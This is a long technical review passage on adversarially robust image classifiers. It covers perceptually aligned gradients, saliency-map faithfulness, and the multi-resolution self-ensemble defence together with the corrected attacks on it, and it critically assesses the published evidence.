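where x is the damaged photograph and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term makes the image look more like its class, and the second penalises changes outside the hole. The method needs the class y, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged photograph. Santurkar and colleagues show examples of inpainting without a numerical score. Some of the failures are plausible pictures that differ from the original, and others are obviously wrong.

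A robust classifier can also be used for super-resolution. A small image is enlarged by copying pixels, then changed to raise the score of its class while staying within a small distance of the enlarged version. On Restricted ImageNet photographs shrunk eightfold, this method had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the average squared pixel error falls, of 21.53 decibels. Bicubic interpolation, a standard smooth enlargement method, had 21.30. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but the difference is only about 5% less squared error. The visible improvement is larger because the classifier sharpens the parts that matter for the class, such as an animal's face. The ratio doesn't reflect the benefit of sharp detail that is plausible but doesn't match the original pixels.

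### The effect of the training norm and budget

Nearly all the 2019 pictures come from networks trained against ℓ2 changes, with one budget per dataset. Santurkar and colleagues mention that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 1.0 gave almost the same results as their usual one at 0.5. The effect disappears without adversarial training, so the pictures must depend on the budget somewhere between 0 and 0.5.

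The amount of robustness may also matter. Salvatore and colleagues got recognisable samples from two highly robust CIFAR-10 networks but not from a less robust one. However, they started from plain noise, which makes recognisable results less likely than starting from class-based images, as Santurkar and colleagues did.

There is less evidence on how the choice of norm in training affects optimised images. Santurkar and colleagues trained networks only to tell horses from zebras, then used them to turn images of one animal into the other. Optimising against the ℓ2 network added or removed stripes. An ℓ∞ network appeared to have learned to associate blue sky with horses, so turning a zebra into a horse changed the background instead of the animal. Blue sky is a useful robust feature when there are only two classes and most of the horse photographs contain it. This one case doesn't show that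 ℓ∞ training generally gives worse images. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the task, since a network with more classes to separate would have to learn more about the animals themselves.

The horse and zebra example points to a broader limit of class scores, which measure how much evidence an image contains for one class over the others, not whether the scene is possible. A patch of fur without an animal, or an extra pair of eyes, could raise the "dog" score as much as a well-formed dog would, because the objective has no term for the number of parts or how they fit together.

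The objective doesn't include diversity either. Santurkar and colleagues describe their samples as diverse, but they give no score that measures diversity separately from quality. They draw all the starting images for a class from a single normal distribution, which can't represent several distinct typical views, such as a bird in flight and a bird on a branch. They suggest a mixture of distributions instead.

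### Robust classifiers and diffusion models

Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) reports an FID of 6.81 on ImageNet for its best model, after fairly short training and without the usual technique for strengthening the influence of the class label. The robust classifier's FID of 36.0 isn't strictly comparable, because the images were a different size. But BigGAN already scored 7.4 in 2019, so age alone doesn't explain the classifier's poor FID.

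Some recent work tries to train classifiers that can also generate images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) treats a classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to likely images and high energy to unlikely ones. Adversarial examples for a standard network tend to have high energy, and adversarial training brings their energy closer to that of clean images. The proposed method trains one network on clean images, adversarial images and labels together, so that it can classify, resist attacks and generate images. The network also estimates how likely an image is, which a class score does not measure.

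Researchers also use diffusion models to make classifiers more robust, by adding the images they generate to adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those representations are already partly robust. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), small classifiers trained on a diffusion model's frozen features resisted some attacks without full adversarial training, though they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images.

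## Why the input gradients of robust classifiers resemble objects

With a robust classifier, a single gradient computed at an ordinary photograph often shows the outline of the object, whereas an optimised image takes dozens or hundreds of gradient steps to make.

### From a gradient to a saliency map

A common way to turn the input gradient of a class score, f_c(x), into a saliency map is to take the absolute value of every derivative and keep the largest of the three at each pixel:

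S(pixel) = max over red, green and blue of |∂f_c / ∂x|.

A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. It may not have contributed much to the score, and other methods, such as integrated gradients, try to measure that contribution. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph. It then multiplies the average for each pixel value by how much that value changed along the path.

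Input-gradient maps from standard networks mostly look like scattered noise. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the maps of adversarially trained networks showed structures from the photograph. Kaur and colleagues later coined the name perceptually aligned gradients. They also found the effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the image, so it isn't specific to adversarial training. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that researchers use the name for both clear saliency maps and recognisable optimised images.

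### The linear case

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier that has two classes and no constant term. Its score is z · x and its gradient is z. The distance from the image to the decision boundary is the smallest ℓ2 budget that brings the score to zero, which for a linear classifier is

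ρ(x) = |x · z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment of the image and its saliency map. For an image of fixed length, the boundary can move further away only if the gradient turns towards the image or its negative.

An "image" with two values, 0.6 and 0.8, has length 1. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, its score is zero, so it lies on the boundary. With weights of 1 and 0, it is 0.6 from the boundary. The greatest possible distance is 1, which requires weights in the same proportion as the image, such as 0.6 and 0.8.

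This result alone can't explain the saliency maps of real networks. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its map doesn't change when a dog moves from one side of the picture to the other. The alignment it requires is also slight. An ImageNet photograph whose values are typically around 0.5 has a length of about 194. To be at a distance of 3 from the decision boundary, the ℓ2 budget used to train the robust ResNet-50, it needs a cosine with the gradient of only 0.015. That is about six times the typical value for a random direction, but the image and the gradient are still almost at right angles.

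### Where the argument weakens for deep networks

In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every value in the image doubles every score, and the score still equals x · ∇f(x). Real networks have constant terms, called biases, and Etmann and colleagues show that these add a second part:

f_i(x) = x · ∇f_i(x) + β_i(x),

where β_i(x) collects the effect of all the biases. A network can therefore put distance between an image and the boundary through β, without any alignment. There is a further gap because the boundary depends on the difference between two classes' scores, whereas a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one.

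To see how much this matters, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths of regularisation. They made the networks more robust by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, rather than by adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off as the biases had more influence.

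The evidence from individual images is weaker. On MNIST, images further from the boundary had better aligned maps, but in the ImageNet networks distance and alignment had no visible correlation. The product x · ∇f(x) was also negative about as often as positive. Alignment uses the absolute value of this product, so a gradient that resembles the photographic negative of the image counts as a match. The linear argument therefore describes a trend across networks but doesn't explain why a particular photograph gets a clear map.

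### The training norm affects how sparse the map is

Etmann and colleagues measured distance only in ℓ2 and left open whether another norm would give a different result. It does in the two-value example. Suppose training requires a score of 1 on the image (0.6, 0.8) and otherwise makes the classifier as hard to attack as possible. An ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the length of the gradient, and the shortest gradient that gives a score of 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which is identical to the image. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. That sum is 1.4 for (0.6, 0.8) but only 1.25 for (0, 1.25), which also gives a score of 1. Training against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours a gradient that is zero at the darker value.

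*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow, and the attack budget and the penalty on the weights shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is optimal on clean data. Among such classifiers, it minimises the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The training objective differs slightly from that of standard adversarial training, and the theorem doesn't cover deep networks.

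In experiments with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50s on ImageNet, the share of derivatives close to zero rose with the ℓ∞ training budget. Shrinking the whole gradient would also raise that share, but Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale, rose too. Training against ℓ2 attacks didn't raise it. A map with a few bright pixels on a dark background may therefore look tidy because of the norm used in training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bright pixels are on the object.

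### Gradients as directions to the nearest boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the gradient with the decision boundary rather than with the image. "Normal" is a pun on the normal vector, the direction at right angles to a surface. For a linear classifier, the gradient is normal to the boundary, so it gives the most direct route to another class. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of image space. If the nearest piece of boundary lies outside the photograph's region, the gradient at the photograph may not be normal to any part of the actual boundary.

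The gradient is a better guide if it changes slowly. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the gradient there. If moving a distance r from x changes the gradient by at most λr, then

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

Robust networks tend to have gradients that change slowly, so their saliency maps should be closer to the normal to the decision boundary. On ImageNet, the average distance between the saliency map and the normal was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50, 0.41 for one trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3, and 1.61 and 2.25 for two trained against ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 59.9 to 1.23.

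These drops in distance exaggerate the improvement. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 59.9 means that Wang and colleagues did not scale the gradients to length 1 before comparing them. Robust networks have much shorter gradients, and any two short vectors are close together, whatever their directions. The angle between the gradients would have been a fairer measure.

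A second experiment can test whether a map looks better because it is closer to the boundary's normal. For 1,500 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of each map's total lay inside a box drawn around the object.

| Map | Standard ResNet50 | ℓ2-robust ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the photograph | 47% | 60% |
| Gradient at the nearest adversarial example | 47% | 60% |
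| Integrated gradients | 50% | 65% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the nearest adversarial example | 54% | 74% |

The second row was no better than the first, but it should have been if the standard network's maps were poor because they missed the boundary's normal. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to average over several nearby pieces of boundary, as in the last row. But robust training added 13 to 20 points in every row, including those that already used the boundary, so the direction of the boundary itself must have changed. The account doesn't explain why the new direction looks more like an object.

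### Sensitivity along and away from natural images

Srinivas and colleagues' explanation assumes that natural images lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than image space. It differs from a network's perceptual manifold, which can also contain unnatural images. Some small changes to a photograph of a dog keep it on the data manifold, such as dimming the light or turning the dog's head slightly, but adding separate noise to every pixel moves it off.

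Any small perturbation u splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, u = u_on + u_off, and the gradient g splits in the same way. The change in the score is then approximately

g · u = g_on · u_on + g_off · u_off.

Suppose no small change away from the surface affects the network's score. Then g_off must be zero, because otherwise a small step in its direction would change the score. The rest of the gradient points from one natural image towards another, so it should look like something that could appear in a photograph.

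The same reasoning gives a measure of how far a network falls short. For very weak random noise,

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² = (mean squared change in score from u_off) / (mean squared change from u).

If g has a component g_on of length 3 along the surface and a component g_off of length 4 away from it, the ratio is 16/25, or 64%. Shortening g_off to 1 lowers the ratio to 10%. The two sides of the theorem are nearly the same quantity written in two ways, so the theorem explains little unless robust training does shrink g_off more than g_on.

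Penalising the squared length of the gradient might reduce g_off more than g_on. The penalty is the sum of a penalty on g_on and one on g_off. The network needs some of g_on, because the classes differ along the surface, but it can reduce g_off without becoming less accurate on the training images. Srinivas and colleagues don't prove that training works this way.

They also expect the gradient to leave out the background. For an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities,

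∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

If the background is independent of the class, it contributes equally to every term and cancels, leaving only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. In datasets such as ImageNet, the background often carries information about the class, so even an ideal classifier's map could mark it.

The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are harder to fit into this account. The predictive patterns they found in adversarial perturbations vary from one real photograph to another, so these patterns lie along the surface. A network could still use them after losing all sensitivity to changes away from the surface. Off-manifold robustness therefore can't be the whole reason robust gradients look clean, unless we define the surface coarsely enough to exclude these patterns.

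### What happened to alignment as robustness grew

The definition was coarse in practice. Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each CIFAR-10 image. They treated the other 2,944 directions as leading away from the surface, so these would have included fine patterns that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

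They trained ResNet18 networks to many levels of robustness, using a gradient penalty, random noise and ℓ2 adversarial training, and then added random noise of equal size either along the surface or away from it. Networks with little or no robust training reacted more strongly to noise away from the surface. As robustness increased, this reaction weakened while the reaction to noise along the surface stayed about the same. With still more regularisation, both reactions weakened and accuracy fell steeply. All the training methods produced this pattern, which supports the idea that networks lose useless sensitivity first.

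To measure alignment, they compared each gradient with the output of a diffusion model. From such a model one can calculate the score function, the change that would make an image more probable:

∇ log p(x) ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ²,

where D(x) is the model's denoised version of the image and σ is the noise level. They rated the similarity of the two pictures with LPIPS, a measure that compares the activations of another network and agrees well with people's judgements of similarity.

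On CIFAR-10, gradient alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. It also fell at the highest levels of robustness on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-sized ImageNet photographs it only rose, but those networks were ready-made and none was robust enough to have lost most of its accuracy.

The score function is an imperfect standard here. It describes everything that would make the image more natural, including the background, while the gradient of an ideal classifier should leave out whatever doesn't distinguish the classes. For a cleaner test, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A", which carried no information about the label, above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

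### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, training for aligned gradients might produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* without showing the network any adversarial examples. For each training image x with label y, they minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_c(x), g(x, c) ) ],

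where g(x, c) is a target for the gradient of class c. The second term is zero when every gradient points in the same direction as its target. It doesn't restrict the length of the gradient, so the method isn't simply another gradient penalty.

Nobody knows the right targets, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. For three of them, they subtracted x from another image, which was either an arbitrary training image of class c, the average of all training images in that class, or the training image in that class most similar to x. For the fourth, they used a diffusion model and took the difference between its score function for class c and its score function for images in general. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budgets.

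| ResNet-18 trained with | No attack | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Targets from one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Targets from class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Targets from the most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Targets from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
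| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Robustness also grew with λ, the weight on alignment. With diffusion targets, accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 0% at λ = 0, 22.53% at 0.1, 48.34% at 0.5, 50.87% at 1 and 55.39% at 2. Ganz and colleagues judged by eye that the images they optimised against these networks looked more like the target classes as λ increased.

The method did better than adversarial training where data were scarce. On STL, which has 5,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes, it reached 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. With an image transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it reached 57.80% under ℓ2 attack, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than adversarial training, with 29.25% compared with 30.51%.

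The method is comparable to adversarial training for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ baseline was also weak, since ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training gave a ResNet-18 44.37% robust accuracy at the same budget in the *Generalist++* experiments. Training with diffusion targets also reduced clean accuracy by 15 points, a larger drop than in either adversarially trained network.

It's less clear that the robustness came from *perceptual* alignment. The difference between an arbitrary truck photograph and a given cat photograph looks like a double exposure, which few people would call a sensible guide to turning the cat into a truck. Yet the ResNet-18 trained with such targets reached 46.63% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. Any target built from whole images consists largely of broad shapes and colours and changes smoothly from one photograph to the next. Forcing the gradient to match it may keep the network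 from relying on fine patterns, whether or not the target means anything to a person. The transformer reached only 15.47% with one-image targets, though, so the quality of the target matters more there.

Aligned gradients also helped adversarially trained networks. Adding the alignment term to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% and ℓ2 accuracy from 57.41% to 62.66%. In a related approach, *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* uses bounding boxes and object outlines as ready-made saliency maps during adversarial training.

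### Sensible maps and faithful maps

A sensible saliency map marks what a person would expect, while a faithful one correctly describes what the network computed. The gradients of standard and robust networks are equally correct, since each is the derivative of its own network's function. If a standard network relies on fine patterns scattered across the picture, a noisy map describes it accurately. Robust training replaces that network with another whose gradient is easier to look at.

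A map that looks sensible can also be unfaithful. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited by Srinivas and colleagues, found that some methods produce visually striking maps that are independent of the model's behaviour. Such a map might show a horse's outline only because the picture contains a horse. If a classifier of horses and zebras relied on blue sky to recognise horses, a faithful map should mark the sky, even though it would look wrong and score poorly on a test that rewards maps for staying on the animal.

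Scores based on bounding boxes have this problem. Wang and colleagues justify them as a test of whether the network associates relevant features with the label, which concerns the network more than the map. They also found that many boxes missed relevant objects or were too large.

The gradients of robust networks may still be more faithful. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, and in a standard network it can become inaccurate after a change too faint to see. If a robust network's gradient changes more slowly, it correctly predicts the effect of larger changes, such as erasing part of the object. One could test this by making increasingly large changes to the image and measuring the difference between the predicted and actual change in the score, relative to the size of the gradient. The distances that Wang and colleagues report don't settle the question,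 because they depend on the size of the gradients.

### Fracture detectors and surgeons' annotations

Experts' markings on medical images provide a more specific standard than a box around an object. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) adapted five robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench and one standard network to detect fractures in X-rays, retraining only the last layer of each on 9,246 images. Experts marked 69 X-rays with fractures to show the regions that mattered for the diagnosis. The paper describes these experts in one place as an orthopaedic surgeon, in another as a radiologist and in a third as two surgeons.

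Najafi and colleagues counted how many of the marked points fell within the brightest 15% of each map. Selecting pixels at random would cover about 15% of the points. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against ten steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | No attack | Under attack | Covered by saliency map | Covered by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
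| MeanSparse | 99.21% | 86.96% | 62.72% | 57.36% |
| Swin | 97.63% | 82.21% | 59.08% | 53.34% |
| NIG | 97.63% | 79.45% | 47.99% | 45.74% |
| Revisiting | 99.01% | 78.85% | 60.88% | 52.36% |
| Light | 98.62% | 69.37% | 40.47% | 24.78% |
| Standard | 93.48% | 0% | 25.84% | 10.59% |

All five robust networks did better than the standard one, often by a wide margin. Their order only roughly follows their robustness, since the network labelled "Revisiting" ranks fourth under attack and second for its saliency maps. The surgeons also looked at maps for ten of the X-rays and judged that the more robust networks focused more on the fractures.

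However, the study included only one standard network, so it can't isolate the effect of robustness. That network was also the least accurate on clean X-rays, and lower accuracy alone might make a network focus less on fractures. The robust networks also differ from it and from each other in design and training. A stronger comparison would pair each robust network with a standard network of the same design.

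The study also measures only whether the maps are sensible. Najafi and colleagues did make occlusion maps, which show how the output changes when a patch of the X-ray is covered and so come closer to testing what the network uses. But they didn't include these maps in the coverage figures, or measure how much covering the fracture lowers the networks' confidence compared with covering healthy bone. A doctor who sees a bright spot on the fracture can't tell from these results whether the network would have given the same answer without the fracture.

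### Casper's argument

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2023 series of posts *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that adversarial examples and interpretability should be studied together. Part of his case is that more robust networks are more interpretable, and vice versa.

If an interpretable classifier is one whose gradient resembles the object, the evidence that robust classifiers are interpretable is fairly good. Several teams found the effect with different training methods, datasets and measures, and it was substantial in the box test. The main exception is that very heavy regularisation makes the gradients worse again. The evidence for the converse, that interpretable classifiers are robust, comes mostly from experiments by Ganz and colleagues. Their classifiers did become robust, but some of the targets were hardly interpretable.

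Robustness and object-like gradients could also occur together without either causing the other. Etmann et al. and Srinivas et al. both used a plain gradient penalty, which doesn't directly reward either property, and their networks gained both. On this view, both result from removing sensitivity that the network doesn't need for its task.

In the same series, Casper argues that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical tasks, such as finding and fixing a network's faults. None of these studies measured whether a robust network's saliency maps, however clear, helped anyone do that. Finding out whether the maps at least help people predict a network's behaviour requires experiments with people.

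## Recognisable optimised images without adversarial training

Adversarial training makes optimised images recognisable, and so do at least two other methods. One changes the classifier so that it processes each photograph at several resolutions. The other uses an ordinary network and changes how the optimiser represents the image.

### A classifier that reads four resolutions at once

Human eyes constantly make small movements, so people never have to judge an object from one fixed picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier with a similar kind of input. They prepare a CIFAR photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as follows:

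1. Shrink the photograph to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and keep the original as a fourth version.
2. Add random noise to each version, enlarge it to 32 by 32 pixels and add noise again.
3. Shift each version at random by up to three pixels in each direction, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
4. Stack the four versions, so that each pixel position has 12 numbers instead of 3.

They took a ResNet152 already trained on ImageNet, replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 numbers per pixel, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The weight updates had to be small, because with larger updates the network became accurate on clean images but not robust.

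An attacker needs a perturbation that works on all four versions at once. Shrinking the photograph to 4 pixels a side replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with roughly its average, so a fine pattern of lighter and darker pixels almost vanishes from that version, but a broad change of shape or colour survives.

### Combining the predictions of many layers

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of a ResNet152. Attacks on the network's final prediction caused errors only in the classifiers on the last few layers. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted "dog".

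They therefore combine the predictions from many layers into what they call a self-ensemble. A simple average would be easy to attack, because one extreme score from one layer can outweigh all the others. Their rule, CrossMax, has three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives to that class.
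3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest score, and predict the class with the highest result.

Here is an example with three layers, where an attacker has pushed one layer's score for "car" to 20:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3, attacked | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Layer 1 after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
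| Layer 2 after steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 after steps 1 and 2 | −20 | −17 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The average gives "car" and CrossMax gives "cat". When the researchers combined ten separate ResNet18s and attacked them with perturbations of up to 4/255, the full CrossMax rule kept 22% accuracy. Leaving out both subtractions, or only the second, reduced accuracy to 4%, and reversing their order reduced it to 0%.

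### The reported robust accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for networks that use randomness. This version runs two attacks in sequence.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, after both attacks | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions only | 41.44% | 21.88% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
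| Self-ensemble | 53.12% | 43.75% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.88% | 68.75% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.13% | 72.65% | 51.28% | 43.04% |
| Best network on RobustBench | 73.71% | – | 42.67% | – |

The reported figures for three self-ensembles without adversarial training would have ranked them third on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and first for CIFAR-100. But all the CIFAR-10 results in the table come from 128 test images, so a figure of 72% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

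The reported accuracies also seem to come from running the attacked images through the network again, with new random noise that can undo a successful attack. The lower figures count an image as misclassified once either attack succeeds. An attacker with one attempt would reduce accuracy to roughly the higher figure, and one who can keep trying would reduce it further. On the lower figures, the CIFAR-100 classifier without adversarial training is about 5 points behind the best RobustBench network instead of 5 points ahead.

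### The interpretability-robustness hypothesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to support the more general claim that if the attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will be robust. They call this the interpretability-robustness hypothesis. Researchers usually reason in the opposite direction, starting with a robust network and finding that its optimised images are recognisable.

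The images from the multi-resolution classifier fit the hypothesis well. With a very large perturbation budget of 128/255, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a white cloud into snow on a mountain. Starting from plain grey, 400 gradient steps produced recognisable objects for the CIFAR-100 classes. A standard ResNet152 and a leading adversarially trained network also classified an "apple" made this way as an apple, whereas "apples" optimised against either of those two networks were classified as apples only by the network they were made for.

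If the hypothesis were true, looking at a classifier's optimised images would be a quick test of its robustness. Ganz and colleagues had already found some support for the hypothesis, since networks they trained to have object-like gradients became more robust.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

The first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack that reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to almost zero. The attack ran projected gradient descent in up to 20 rounds, each limited to a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output rather than from the original photograph.

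In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reran the code and found that the perturbation grew to 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could take it to 160/255, which is twenty times the 8/255 budget and more than half the full intensity range. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later.

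When Fort kept his own attack within the budget, he measured robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He calls the figure preliminary and doesn't say how many images he used to measure it. He also tested a stronger classifier, a self-ensemble of 54 layers, while the disputed test used one from a quick public demonstration.

### The corrected attack

Zhang and colleagues then published a corrected version with seven authors, three of whom had joined from a separate evaluation of the same defence. They trained the classifier with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code and, using AutoAttack, measured robust accuracies close to those reported.

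Two features of the defence mask its gradients. The random noise and shifts change the gradient on every pass, so a single gradient is unreliable. CrossMax picks out one layer's score for each class, so the gradient can contain little information about most of the other layers. Zhang and colleagues dealt with the randomness by averaging the gradient over up to 100 random versions of the input. To get around CrossMax, they replaced it with a plain average, made adversarial examples for that easier target and fed them to the original classifier. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above, except AutoAttack and the last row.

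| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made for the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

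Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for gradient masking themselves. On CIFAR-100, one of their adversarially trained classifiers scored 57.81% with CrossMax and about 40% with a plain average, and they argued that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But they attacked each version separately and don't report trying the examples made for one version on the other, the test that exposed the problem.

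Another existing test would also have given a warning. Evaluators rebuild the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then check whether their attack finds it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

### What remains of the claim

Both sides now agree that the near-zero result was wrong. Their corrected CIFAR-100 figures, over 20% and 13.6%, don't contradict each other, because they come from different classifiers and attacks. The 13.6% figure was also measured on 100 images, so its standard error is about 3 points.

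The released classifier is therefore somewhat robust, since a standard network would score zero. But its 10.9% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' 2018 network scores on RobustBench, so it isn't a substitute for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the stronger classifiers, including the one with a reported 78.13%, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

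Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as failures. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images attacked within the 8/255 budget and a short list of classes. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. If people see the new class too, the image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, so the objection is fair in principle. But to bring CIFAR-100 accuracy back from 13.6% to 47.9%, people would have to agree with the classifier on about 34 of the 100 test images. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the perturbations in their own adversarial examples resembled the target class and others didn't.

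This classifier is evidence against the hypothesis. Optimising an image against it gives a recognisable object, yet a small, well-chosen change to most photographs still fools it. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same combination of interpretable perturbations and low robustness. These findings are compatible with the results of Ganz and colleagues, because training a network to have aligned gradients may make it more robust even if aligned gradients from another source don't.

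Some of the strongest attacks on this classifier don't look meaningful, so one could defend the hypothesis by saying that the classifier doesn't meet its condition. But evaluators would then have to find the strongest attacks before applying the hypothesis, and those attacks already measure robustness directly.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) also used several resolutions in the attack, expressing the perturbation as a sum of images of different sizes and optimising it against seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once. The resulting images looked like the target classes, even though the optimisation did not use their robust classifier.

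Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, developed this into a general method for making images with CLIP. They write the image I as

I = ½ + ½ tanh( resize(P₁) + resize(P₂) + … + resize(P₂₂₄) ),

where P_r is a colour image of r by r pixels and "resize" enlarges it to 224 by 224. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the pixel values of I stay between 0 and 1. P₁ is a single colour spread over the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ has full detail.

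The optimiser changes all the components at once to maximise

the average over models i and augmentations j of cos( fᵢ(augmentⱼ(I)), uᵢ ),

where fᵢ is the image encoder of the i-th CLIP model and uᵢ is that model's representation of the prompt, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". An augmentation here is a random shift of up to 56 pixels combined with random noise. Each of the 100 steps averages the gradient over 32 augmented copies and three CLIP models.

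The augmentations make it hard for the optimiser to use patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, because a shift or some noise destroys their effect. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) had already combined such augmentations (random geometric changes, colour changes and noise) with penalties on the image. According to Fort and Whitaker, neither the augmentations nor the resolutions are enough on their own.

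The earlier demonstration by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which used a prompt about the University of Cambridge, shows what each part adds. Optimising only the full-resolution pixels gave noise. Adding noise during the optimisation gave a hint of structure, and random shifts made the shapes of buildings visible. Adding all the resolutions then gave a clear picture.

Fort and Whitaker found that using several models made little difference, although it should also discourage patterns that work on only one of them. One CLIP model was enough, though some models gave poor images for no obvious reason. The images also tended to contain the prompt's content as text, which Fort and Whitaker countered by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight.

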